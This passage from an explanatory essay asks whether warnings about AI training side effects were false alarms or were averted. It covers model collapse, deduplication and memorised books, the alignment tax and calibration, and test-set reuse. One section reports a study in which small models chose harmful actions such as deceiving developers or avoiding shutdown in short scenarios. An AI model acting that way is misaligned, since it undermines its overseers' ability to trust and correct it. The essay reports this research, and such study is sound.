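Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*. They found that when training sets mix real and synthetic data in fixed proportions, a synthetic share as small as 1 per cent can cause collapse. Mixing in real data does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

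Dohmatob and colleagues used the word "collapse" differently. Developers normally expect more data to bring a model's error closer to the minimum, and a model has collapsed in this sense when more data stops doing so. Suppose the synthetic examples follow a slightly different rule from the real ones. A model trained on both learns a compromise between the two rules, and adding more of the same mixture only makes it learn the compromise more precisely.

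In the simplest version of their mathematics, the error that remains even with unlimited data is proportional to the square of the synthetic share. A dataset that is 1 per cent synthetic leaves one ten-thousandth of the error of an entirely synthetic one, and a dataset that is 10 per cent synthetic leaves one hundredth. A developer with little data would probably never notice such a small error, because other errors would be much larger. It could matter to a company that spends heavily on larger datasets to gain small improvements.

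The two papers' results are compatible. In the regression example with accumulating data, the error after ten generations was about 0.155, whereas ten batches of real data would have reduced it to about 0.009. Gerstgrasser and colleagues would say that the model avoided collapse, because the error did not grow without limit. But the extra data did not reduce the error as real data would have, which is what Dohmatob and colleagues mean by collapse.

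Their theory also covers more than machine-written text, because it counts any data as synthetic if their distribution differs from that of the test data. Human writing that differs in this way would have the same effect. But the theory leaves out the possibility that synthetic data might be more useful than the real data they dilute.

In more recent theoretical work covering several developers at once, *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represented models as points in a network, with an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first one's output. They defined collapse as an error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would produce. Under mild conditions, a model collapses if it receives information, directly or through other models, from a model that keeps retraining with no direct or indirect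 input from a stable source such as real data.

Access to a stable source is therefore not always enough to prevent collapse. In one of their examples, a model learns from both a stable source and a second model that trains only on its own output, and the first model still collapses. A developer could keep all its human-written text and still see its model collapse if it also trained on the output of a developer that had not kept its own. Y(0) then depends on what the rest of the industry does, as in the other cases where developers influence one another.

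### Experiments with large-scale pretraining

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested the predictions on more realistic language models. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The real data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A model with 7 billion parameters wrote the two main kinds of synthetic data. For *rephrased* data, it rewrote web pages in clearer English or as questions and answers. For *textbook-style* data, it wrote new educational text from outlines based on web material.

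Training on rephrased text alone gave about the same error as training on web text. With a large data budget, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached a given error five to ten times faster than web text alone. Training on textbook-style text alone gave notably higher error, especially with small amounts of data. A mixture that was two thirds textbook-style text also did worse than web text alone, but a mixture that was one third textbook-style text did better than web text after about 20 billion tokens.

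Kang and colleagues called this mixed evidence on model collapse. The results contradict the claim that all synthetic data make a model worse, but fit the claim that some synthetic data do. A likely reason for the difference is that a rephrased page retains much of the information in the human-written original, while a textbook chapter generated from an outline depends more on information already in the generating model.

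The experiments covered only one round of training on synthetic data, so they could not show whether errors build up over generations. The results for larger models are also uncertain. Kang and colleagues extrapolated their curves to models larger than any they had trained, and the extrapolation predicted that models trained only on rephrased text would fall behind those trained on web text as size increased.

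Newer work shows that synthetic data can perform well when developers design them with collapse in mind. Researchers at the French company Pleias and several universities trained models entirely on synthetic text based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. *It's All Training* (2026) compared one of these, with 600 million parameters, with two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia itself and the other on educational PDFs. The synthetic version scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones, even after the other two were given extra training in answering questions.

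The researchers name model collapse as a risk, and describe the Wikipedia passages and the variety of tasks as protection against it. When they tried the simpler method of giving one large model a rotating set of instructions, its questions converged on a narrow range of phrasings and formats. They therefore trained a separate model to write questions and deliberately varied the type, difficulty, style and language. This is evidence that the questions would have lacked variety without the precaution, but it concerns the output of a single model, not a decline over several generations.

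### Whether developers met the condition

Theory predicts the most severe collapse when developers discard real data and train each model only on the last one's output. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that leading developers do neither. Meta trained its first three Llama models on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens, and finishing a model doesn't remove existing text from the web. The main laboratories had also already collected large amounts of text from before AI writing became common, so they didn't need new measures to preserve it.

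Public datasets follow the same practice. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, so developers who use it train on old and new web pages together. The obvious reason to combine snapshots is to get more text, and developers had this reason before anyone warned of model collapse. They would probably have kept their real data without the warning, so T(0) = 1 for that precaution.

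Some developers have also added synthetic text on purpose. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset in which the chip company NVIDIA combined web pages with rephrased versions of them. NVIDIA's stated reason was that strict quality filters had removed about 90 per cent of the text from similar datasets, leaving too little for long training runs. The mixture contains real data, as the theory recommends, but the aim was more good text.

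The motives for other precautions are harder to establish. Microsoft trained an early Phi model mostly on synthetic textbooks and brought back selected web data in later versions. According to *It's All Training*, relying on a single kind of textbook had left such models vulnerable to a loss of variety. That would be a good reason to return to web data, but it doesn't show that Microsoft acted on the warning about model collapse. *It's All Training* is clearer about its own design, since it cites Shumailov and colleagues when it describes the risk. But the researchers had another reason to start from Wikipedia, because it let them control which facts the models learned.

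Filters that remove low-quality pages could also remove some machine-written text. Developers were using such filters before the warning, and low-quality pages were a problem even earlier. Google began ranking mass-produced articles lower in its search results in 2011, when people wrote most of them. A developer with a general quality filter may therefore have taken part of the precaution without considering model collapse.

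Developers now have to deal with more machine-written text. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites a projection that up to 74 per cent of newly indexed web pages may contain text that AI has written or altered. It also reports that AI text became about four times as common among top search results between 2023 and 2025. Neither figure measures the share of AI text in a training set, which also depends on how many older pages the set contains and what the developer filters out.

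Evidence from recently released models is weaker. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative economy, says the published evidence is "mixed" on whether these models show the predicted loss of variety. Even if the loss were clear, it could not be attributed to recent web text on that basis alone, because companies also change their fine-tuning from one model to the next. Companies keep most of their training data secret. Hugging Face notes that very little is known about how developers assembled the training data even for Llama 3, a model that anyone can download.

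### One warning with eight definitions

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of it. Some definitions concern a model's average error on real data, others concern which kinds of output disappear or appear, and one concerns how much additional data helps. Researchers sometimes switched definitions within a single paper.

Researchers who define collapse differently can draw opposite conclusions from the same graph. In one experiment with generated faces, a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who required the error to grow without limit, thought the same result better supported the view that accumulating data avoids collapse.

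Each definition therefore has to be judged separately. The next table does this for language models so far, with keeping real data counted as the main precaution.

| What "collapse" means | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rises catastrophically | Small models degraded within a few generations when researchers replaced their data; developers usually keep theirs | Probably averted by a practice adopted for other reasons |
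| Average error rises at all | In one round of training, rephrased text did no harm, but textbook-style text alone did | False alarm for rephrased text at the sizes tested; the side effect appeared with textbook-style text |
| Average error grows without limit | In linear regression, it does if data are replaced and does not if they accumulate | Undecided, because there have been too few generations |
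| Variety shrinks to nothing | Certain if data are replaced, but extremely slow for a large body of text | Probably a false alarm for any realistic number of generations |
| More data help less than expected | True in regression with a fixed synthetic share; curves fitted to language models mostly point the other way | Undecided for the largest models |
| Whole categories of data vanish or blur together | Certain eventually if data are replaced; little evidence from realistic training | Undecided |
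| Rare cases vanish | Rare words and contexts go first if data are replaced; image models lost details even when data accumulated | Undecided, and possibly present but undetected |
| Models produce material unlike any real data | It appeared in a small model that researchers fine-tuned repeatedly without real data | Undecided, because models also invent things for other reasons |

The first verdict is only probable, because the experiments behind it used very small models. It also depends on what counts as the precaution. The warning concerned indiscriminate training on model output, and the 2024 paper explicitly advised developers to preserve the original data. Developers who had already done so were protected by an existing habit. If a developer would never have considered discarding its real data, one could say that the dangerous practice was imaginary and the warning a false alarm, but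 the warning was still correct about what the habit prevented.

Schaeffer and colleagues' forecast is similar. They don't expect average error to rise catastrophically or without limit, but they expect models to lose some rare cases, and they cannot estimate how many or how quickly. They consider that loss a real danger, with much of the harm likely to fall on minority groups. Schaeffer and co-author Sanmi Koyejo had also co-written the study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so the forecast is not an independent check on the case for accumulation. The warning about rare cases does not depend on that study, and average test scores are a poor way to detect such losses.

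A proof can show that a developer who repeatedly fits a simple model to nothing but the previous model's output will lose the original distribution. This claim is conditional, so finding that every company kept its real data would not refute it. But the prediction that future versions of GPT would degrade also depended on how companies would choose their data, and mathematics cannot show whether any of them trained this way.

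## Evidence from training the same model with and without the precaution

The most direct way to learn Y(0), the outcome without the precaution, is a *re-run*: training the same model again without the precaution to see whether the side effect appears. Researchers call this an *ablation*. It has three steps:

1. Train a model with the precaution and measure the side effect.
2. Train a second model with the same design, data and settings, but leave out the precaution.
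3. Measure the side effect in the second model in the same way, and compare.

If the side effect appears only in the model trained without the precaution, the precaution was averting it. If it appears in neither model, the warning was a false alarm for models of that size trained that way. If it appears in both, the precaution either failed or only partly worked.

Most side effects come in degrees, so it is useful to know what share of a side effect a precaution averted. That share is the level without the precaution minus the level with it, divided by the level without it. If a model copies 2 per cent of its output from the training data without a filter and 0.5 per cent with one, the filter averted three quarters of the copying.

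Two training runs also differ by chance, because developers start each run from random numbers and shuffle the data. Changing the *seed*, the number that fixes these choices, can change the result. A large difference between two models is probably due to the precaution, but a small one may be due to chance. Re-runs provide no evidence about T(0), because they cannot show why a developer took the precaution.

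Researchers have compared the same model trained with and without a precaution for two well-known warnings. One is that language models will repeat their training data word for word, and the other is that training a model to follow human preferences will weaken its other abilities.

### Memorised text

A model that repeats its training data can reveal personal information or reproduce copyrighted work. In 2020, researchers identified about 600 memorised passages in the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The main precaution is *deduplication*, which means removing repeated text before training.

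Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, tested this precaution on C4, a public dataset of 360 million web documents. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared in it more than 60,000 times. The researchers removed duplicates in two ways. One deleted extra copies of any passage of at least 50 tokens, and the other deleted whole documents that nearly matched another, such as flight advertisements that differed only in dates and place names.

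The researchers trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the original dataset and one on each cleaned version. Each model then wrote 100,000 passages without a prompt. The researchers counted the tokens that were part of a stretch of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data.

| Training data | Output copied after one pass through the data | Output copied after two passes |
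|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Deduplication averted 90 to 93 per cent of the copying after one pass and 83 to 89 per cent after two. The models trained on cleaned data copied more after the second pass, as expected if repetition causes memorisation, since a second pass repeats everything. However, the model trained on the original data copied slightly less.

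These figures probably understate the effect of deduplication, because C4's creators had already deleted repeated paragraphs. The model "without the precaution" was therefore trained on partly deduplicated data, and the experiment measured the added effect of stricter deduplication.

Lee and colleagues treated all copying as a problem, whether the model repeated a phone number or a common phrase. Much of the copied text they looked at was fairly harmless. The experiment is therefore better evidence that deduplication reduces copying than that it prevents harm.

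The same models can also be used to test the warning about leaked test questions. About 4.6 per cent of the documents in C4's validation set, the held-out text that researchers use to measure a model's error, had a near-duplicate in the training data. The model trained on the original data had a much lower error on those documents than the models trained on cleaned data, but about the same error on the rest. Duplicates therefore inflated the scores on leaked text. There was too little of this text to change the overall score much, so a team that looked only at that score would have concluded that the filter did nothing.

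In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave the same three models the beginnings of passages from C4 and checked whether each model completed them exactly. Among passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original dataset, the model trained on the original data completed 3.6 per cent and the one trained without repeated passages completed 1.2 per cent. By this measure, deduplication averted two thirds of the memorisation, compared with about nine tenths in the earlier test, which measured what the models wrote unprompted.

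Deduplication did not help with passages that occurred more than about 100 times, which are the ones models are most likely to memorise. Carlini and colleagues suggested that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some variants. For example, it may count a page with a different header as a new document.

### Why "everything else the same" is hard to achieve

A later comparison showed a much smaller benefit. The Pythia models come in two sets, one trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, and the other on a deduplicated copy. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) found that the models trained on the deduplicated copy memorised only slightly less.

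They said one possible reason is that the second set of models went through its data one and a half times, so it saw about half of the text twice. Precautions that remove data generally create this difficulty. If developers train for less time on the smaller dataset, the models with and without the precaution will have seen different amounts of text. Repeating some of the remaining text partly undoes the precaution, and adding new text changes the data in another way.

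Comparisons between models from different developers are even harder to interpret. Carlini and colleagues tested Meta's OPT models, which were trained on deduplicated data that overlapped with the Pile. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorised a smaller fraction of the Pile than a GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters, which was trained on the Pile itself. Careful data preparation might explain this, but so might differences between the two datasets, and the researchers could not tell which without OPT's training data.

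Such comparisons can still answer simpler questions, such as how much of a model's apparent memorisation is guessing. A model can complete some passages it hasn't memorised, for example by continuing a sequence of numbers. To check for this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages from the Pile to a GPT-Neo model trained on the Pile and a GPT-2 model of similar size trained on other data. The GPT-Neo model completed 40 per cent of them and the GPT-2 model 6 per cent, so guessing explained only a small part of the result.

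### How a low average hid memorised books

In early experiments, Carlini and colleagues found that the comparatively small models they studied rarely memorised text that occurred only once in the training data, and concluded that deduplication was probably a practical remedy. They expected larger models to memorise more.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books and found far more memorisation than earlier work had described. They split each book into overlapping windows of 100 tokens and calculated the probability that a model given the first half of a window would produce the second half exactly. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent, which is usually far higher than the probability of guessing 50 tokens in a row.

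Many of the books came from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, a model Meta released in 2024. The data included Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. On average, the model had memorised about 0.6 per cent of the passages in the collection. If all the books were the same length, the model could have memorised 0.6 per cent of every book, or all of 1,200 books and none of the others.

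In fact, memorisation varied widely between books. The model had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel, but less than 2 per cent of most of the books tested. For 43 per cent of the Harry Potter novel, it had at least an even chance of continuing a passage word for word, compared with 0.12 per cent of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*.

To rule out chance, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the cutoff for Llama 3.1's training data. They found only copyright notices and popular quotations, which also appear outside those books.

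Duplication probably explains much of the difference in how much models memorise of different books. *Memorization* (Ma, Domingo and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3 70B reproduced more of popular books, which are likely to have more copies in the training data. Cooper and colleagues found that the seven largest models they tested, from several companies, had memorised the same passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Those passages contained famous quotations that many websites repeat. A filter that deletes a second copy of a novel may well leave quotations from it in many reviews and essays.

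Together with the re-runs, this suggests that deduplication averts most copying on average but still leaves a good deal of copying from the text that people reproduce most often. However, Cooper and colleagues compared finished models and did not train Llama with and without deduplication. Their results show how much memorisation remained after all of Meta's choices, but not how much any one choice averted.

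The amount of text still memorised also differed between model versions. At a threshold of 1 per cent, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 91 per cent of the Harry Potter novel, compared with 25 per cent for the slightly smaller Llama 1 65B. Meta had trained both on Books3, so whatever protected most of the novel in the first version no longer did so in the later one. The verdict on memorisation is therefore *averted* for most text and *present* for some popular books, a difference that is lost in the average.

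### The alignment tax

Developers fine-tune language models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, usually with examples of the responses that people prefer. The warning is that this training will make models worse at other things, such as mathematics or reading comprehension. Researchers call the loss the *alignment tax*. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

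tax = benchmark score before the training − benchmark score after it.

If a model's average score falls from 60 to 57, the tax is 3 points. A negative tax means the average score rose.

This definition compares a model before and after fine-tuning. To evaluate a precaution, researchers have to fine-tune the same starting model twice, once with the precaution and once without it. The amount averted is the tax without the precaution minus the tax with it. Repeating the fine-tuning takes relatively little compute, because the compute-intensive pretraining happens only once.

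OpenAI made an early comparison of this kind for InstructGPT, a 2022 version of GPT-3 trained with reinforcement learning to follow human preferences. In one variant, the researchers mixed pretraining data into the reinforcement learning, so the model kept training on predicting ordinary text while it learned which responses people preferred. Sun and colleagues note that this approach can reduce the losses, but it uses more computing power and developers have to choose how much old data to include.

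Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, tested selecting the fine-tuning data as a precaution instead. The data were pairs of responses, and people had preferred one response in each pair as less harmful. They fine-tuned each of two models separately on all the pairs, on a random 5 per cent, and on 5 per cent selected to avoid damaging other abilities. They averaged each model's scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and following instructions.

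| Preference data | Points lost by Llama 3.1 8B | Points lost by Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.42 | 1.49 |
| Random 5 per cent | 1.08 | 0.70 |
| Selected 5 per cent | 0.93 | 0.13 |

For Llama, the random sample averted 80 per cent of the loss and the carefully selected one 83 per cent, so nearly all of the benefit came from using less data. If the researchers had compared only the first and last rows, careful selection would have seemed to avert the whole 83 per cent. For Qwen, the random sample averted about half of the loss and the selected one about nine tenths. When a precaution changes two things at once, researchers who compare runs with and without it can credit the wrong change.

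Selection also helped with the purpose of the training, which was to make the models favour the less harmful response. Llama's accuracy at this rose by 10.8 points with the selected pairs, 8.7 with all the pairs and 7.0 with the random ones. Training on the random pairs had avoided most of the tax, but it also improved accuracy the least.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues kept the amount of data the same by dividing the pairs into five equal groups, according to how strongly the original model already favoured one response over the other. They fine-tuned Llama on each group separately. The model lost 0.08 points with the group they rated least risky and 3.48 with the riskiest. Training on a pair changes the model without teaching it much if it already strongly favours the preferred response, and has to make large changes to reverse a strong preference for the rejected one. The choice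 of data can therefore matter a great deal, even though it made little difference to how many points Llama lost in the main comparison.

Sun and colleagues changed the training method and kept the data the same. In ordinary fine-tuning, each step moves the parameters in the direction that most improves safety. Their method first uses a small set of general examples to estimate which directions affect other abilities, then removes the part of each step that lies in those directions. For example, if a step would move one parameter by 3 and another by 4, and only the first affects mathematics, the method would move only the second. With two stages of safety training, this raised the average gain across safety and general benchmarks from 34 to 43 per cent for a Qwen model and from 20 to 33 per cent for a Llama model. Those averages combine safer behaviour with retained ability, so they don't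 show how much loss of ability the method averted.

Even while arguing for this method, Sun and colleagues attribute only part of the tax to conflicting training steps. They say that poorly chosen data, a badly specified goal, excessive refusals and the choice of benchmark can also contribute. A precaution against one of these causes will leave the others in place.

The models lost ability when the researchers fine-tuned them in the ordinary way, and precautions averted much of that loss, so the warning was not a false alarm for models of this size.

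### The loss that accuracy did not show

These comparisons depend on what the benchmarks measure. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, argued that researchers had defined the alignment tax too narrowly by looking at accuracy and overlooking calibration. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 70 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70 per cent should be right.

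Researchers use the *expected calibration error* to measure how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They group the model's answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90 per cent confidence and 40 with 50 per cent confidence, and half of each group is right. The gaps are 0.4 and 0, so the error is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.24.

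Hu and colleagues compared seven models from Google's Gemma 3 family and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family before and after the companies fine-tuned them. The next table shows four of the results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
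| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy changed by no more than 3 points in any of the seven models, and rose in some. Calibration became much worse in all of them. On another hard benchmark, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from about 40 per cent to more than 90 per cent without a matching improvement in accuracy. Someone who measured only the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B would have called the alignment tax a false alarm, although the model had become badly overconfident.

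Hu and colleagues cite earlier reports of the overconfidence, including OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, but researchers had not recognized it as part of the tax. An earlier study of a precaution nearly identical to the one Hu and colleagues proposed had measured accuracy and general predictive error, but not calibration.

That precaution is *merging*, taking a weighted average of the model's parameters before and after fine-tuning. It needs no further training, so comparing a model with and without it takes little extra computation. Hu and colleagues merged two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, with 90 per cent of the weight on the fine-tuned one. On a reasoning benchmark, the merged model had an accuracy of 51.0 per cent and a calibration error of 0.074, compared with 50.7 per cent and 0.198 for the fine-tuned model alone.

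As Hu and colleagues gave more weight to the original model, the merged model became worse at following instructions and its output became more toxic.

The evidence that merging restores calibration is stronger than the evidence about what damaged it. The merged and unmerged models came from the same training, whereas the original and fine-tuned models differed by everything the companies did after pretraining. The companies would have to repeat that training, leaving out one step at a time, to find out which step made the models overconfident.

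### Small re-runs and large models

Biderman and colleagues tested how well small models can stand in for a large one when the side effect is memorisation. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, had memorised 20 per cent of the passages that the largest, with 12 billion, had memorised. A model with 1.4 billion parameters had memorised 55 per cent of them.

The prediction was much better in the other direction, as the largest model had memorised 93 per cent of the passages that the 1.4-billion-parameter model had. If a small model memorises a passage, a larger one probably will too, but a small model's failure to memorise it is only weak evidence that a larger one won't. Biderman and colleagues advised against using small models to predict what larger ones will memorise.

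It is easier to predict how much a large model will memorise in total. Carlini and colleagues found that, in a sample with many repeated passages, the share memorised by GPT-Neo models rose by about 19 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. A developer might be able to use this trend to decide whether deduplication is worthwhile, but not to predict whether a particular medical record will leak.

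Testing the large model early is also a poor substitute. After about a sixth of its training, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model had memorised only half of the passages that it had already seen and would have memorised by the end.

Precautions can also become more effective as models get larger. In the Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, merging improved accuracy over the fine-tuned version by more than 4 points, but in the smaller ones it helped only marginally. A developer who tested merging on a small model might therefore have rejected it, even though it would have worked well on a large one.

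### Precautions that overlap or interact

If two precautions protect against the same side effect, removing one at a time can make both look unnecessary. Suppose a developer deletes both near-duplicate documents and repeated passages to keep a model from copying its training text. Lee and colleagues found that 77 per cent of the documents the first method removed from C4 contained at least one passage the second would have caught. If the developer drops either method, the other will catch much of the same text, and the model may copy little more than before. Dropping both may bring back most of the copying.

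The remedy is to test the precautions in combination. Two precautions require four training runs, and five require 32.

Later training can also change the effect of an earlier precaution. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied the warning that models will learn to behave badly from text about badly behaved AI systems. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different mixtures of text, then gave them short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful, such as deceiving developers or avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model chose the harmful action 45 per cent of the time. A model trained with most text about AI removed chose it 31 per cent of the time, which suggests that the warning was right for models of this size before fine-tuning.

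The researchers also trained a model with extra text about badly behaved AI. Before fine-tuning, it chose the harmful action 51 per cent of the time, 6 percentage points more than the ordinary model. After both models had the same fine-tuning, it chose the harmful action less often than the ordinary model, possibly because a model that has seen more examples of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. Testing the models only before fine-tuning would have led a developer to the opposite conclusion about the extra text from testing them afterwards.

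### Harm that the test does not elicit

Studies of the alignment tax missed calibration because nobody had included it in the measure. Researchers can also miss a side effect by measuring the right thing under the wrong conditions. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 12.5 per cent of *Beloved* when tested with prompts of 50 tokens, and nearly 80 per cent with prompts of 800 tokens. The model was the same, but the shorter prompts did not give it enough context to continue many of the passages.

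Some precautions change what a model outputs without removing what it has learned. Ma and colleagues found that altering a tiny fraction of the parameters in the fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 could reverse its measures against repeating training data. A developer who tested the version with those measures and found no copying would be wrong to conclude that the model had not memorised the text.

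Tests of behaviour have a similar weakness. Tice and colleagues asked models to choose between two written actions because the models were too small to carry out long tasks with software tools. The results show which action the models favoured in a short scenario, but not what a more capable model would do if it could act.

### The cost of a full re-run

Tice and colleagues found that models pretrained with extra text about well-behaved AI scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on tests of general ability than the ordinary model. That may be a small alignment tax, but the difference might also be due to chance. The researchers could not afford to check by training each model again with different seeds, because each one took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor that NVIDIA makes for AI.

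The computation needed to re-run training rises quickly with the size of the model and its training data. Biderman and colleagues use the common approximation that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token. By that approximation, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 280 times as many calculations as the model in the study by Tice and colleagues, which had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. On the same processors and at the same efficiency, one re-run would take about 5.5 million processor-hours.

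Developers have better evidence about precautions in fine-tuning than about those in pretraining. Kim and colleagues could compare more than ten ways of selecting preference data because each required only a short training run. Deduplication happens before pretraining, so a full re-run means pretraining the model again from the start. Companies have little reason to pay for that when, as Lee and colleagues found, deduplication also makes training cheaper and does not make models worse at predicting text.

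Starting from a saved copy of a partly trained model and repeating only the last stage of training saves money. Tice and colleagues did this by adding text about well-behaved AI only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining. After fine-tuning, the model chose the harmful action 15 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for a model that had seen such text throughout pretraining. The cheaper method therefore gave nearly the same result for this precaution.

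The shortcut was less reliable for text about badly behaved AI. The finished model behaved better than the ordinary one when the researchers spread this text throughout pretraining, but could behave worse when they added it only near the end.

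## Evidence from developers who did not take the precaution

Developers sometimes ignore a warning or fail to apply a precaution, and so unintentionally do the training run that would otherwise require a re-run. The finished model directly shows Y(0), the outcome without the precaution. If the side effect does not appear, then Y(0) = 0. Prevention cannot explain its absence, so the warning was a false alarm for that model.

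One such case is rarely enough to show that a warning was a false alarm. The developer may have taken another precaution that had the same effect, or may never have looked for the side effect. Many side effects also appear in only some models. If ten developers skip a precaution and none of their models shows the side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, since at that rate there is about a 1 in 20 chance that none of the ten models would show it. With 100 such developers, the limit falls to 3 per cent.

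### Selection bias among those who ignore warnings

These limits assume that developers who skipped the precaution faced the same risk as those who took it. This assumption often fails when developers choose for themselves whether to take it. A team that knows its data are clean has good reason to ignore a warning about dirty data, so its good results are a poor guide to other teams' results. Careless teams may also ignore warnings, and their bad results make the precaution seem more useful for careful teams than it is. Statisticians call both errors *selection bias*.

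Selection bias is a smaller problem if nearly all developers skip the precaution, because few remain who could differ from those who skipped it. It is also smaller if developers skip the precaution by accident, because confidence in their models' safety was not the reason. Machine learning has a well-studied example of each. For years, researchers everywhere used the same few test sets both to choose their models and to grade them. In 2026, OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of several models during training, which researchers had warned developers not to do.

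### The warning about reused test sets

Before training a model, researchers have to choose its *hyperparameters*, the settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate. Textbooks tell them to divide their data into three parts, train several versions of the model on the training set, pick the version that scores best on the *validation set*, and then grade that version once on the test set.

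If developers pick the version with the best test score, the score they report will be too high, because part of that version's lead is luck. Suppose 30 versions would all get 90 per cent of new examples right, and the test set has 1,000 examples. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the luckiest will score about 92 per cent. Researchers call this *overfitting* to the test set. It can happen even if no test questions have leaked into the training data.

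The inflation can be much larger if researchers use each score to design the next model, which makes the overfitting *adaptive*. For example, someone could submit many sets of random answers to a test of yes-or-no questions. Each set would get about half the questions right, and the scores would show which sets did slightly better. A vote among all the sets, weighted toward the better ones, would then score well above half on this test, although it would be no better than guessing on new questions.

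Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, give the standard formulas for the worst case. Let k be the number of models and n the number of test examples. Leaving out constant factors, the largest error in any model's score is about

- √(log k / n) if researchers choose all the models in advance
- √(k / n) if they can use earlier scores to choose later models.

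For 1,000 models and 10,000 test examples, the first formula gives about 2.6 percentage points and the second about 32.

In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and five co-authors turned this into a general warning about reused data. As a precaution, they proposed adding random noise to the scores, which makes it harder to learn about individual test examples. Most researchers did not adopt it. Four years later, Feldman and colleagues observed that the ordinary method of showing researchers exact scores on a fixed test set was still widely used.

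Many researchers did not even follow the older advice to keep validation and test data apart. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists well-known examples. The answers to the official test set of ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, are not public, so researchers use its validation set as the test set. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a popular programming library, checks a model on those validation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version. RoBERTa's developers likewise kept the version of their language model that scored best on a set of validation examples and reported its score on the same examples.

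*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a "lingering suspicion" that researchers had overfitted to ImageNet, the smaller image benchmark CIFAR-10 and even the test sets used in competitions.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

The obvious check is to test the same models on new examples. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost ten years. They took images from the original sources and repeated the labelling procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they restricted the search to photographs uploaded in about the same period as the originals.

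Every model did worse on the new images. The next table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy on original test set | Accuracy on new test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
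| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

At first sight, this looks like the predicted side effect. But Recht and colleagues split each drop into three parts:

drop = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error.

The *adaptivity gap* is the inflation in accuracy from choosing models by their scores on the old test set. The *distribution gap* is the change in accuracy from the new images being harder or easier. Sampling error is the difference due to chance, which should rarely exceed 1 percentage point with 10,000 new ImageNet images.

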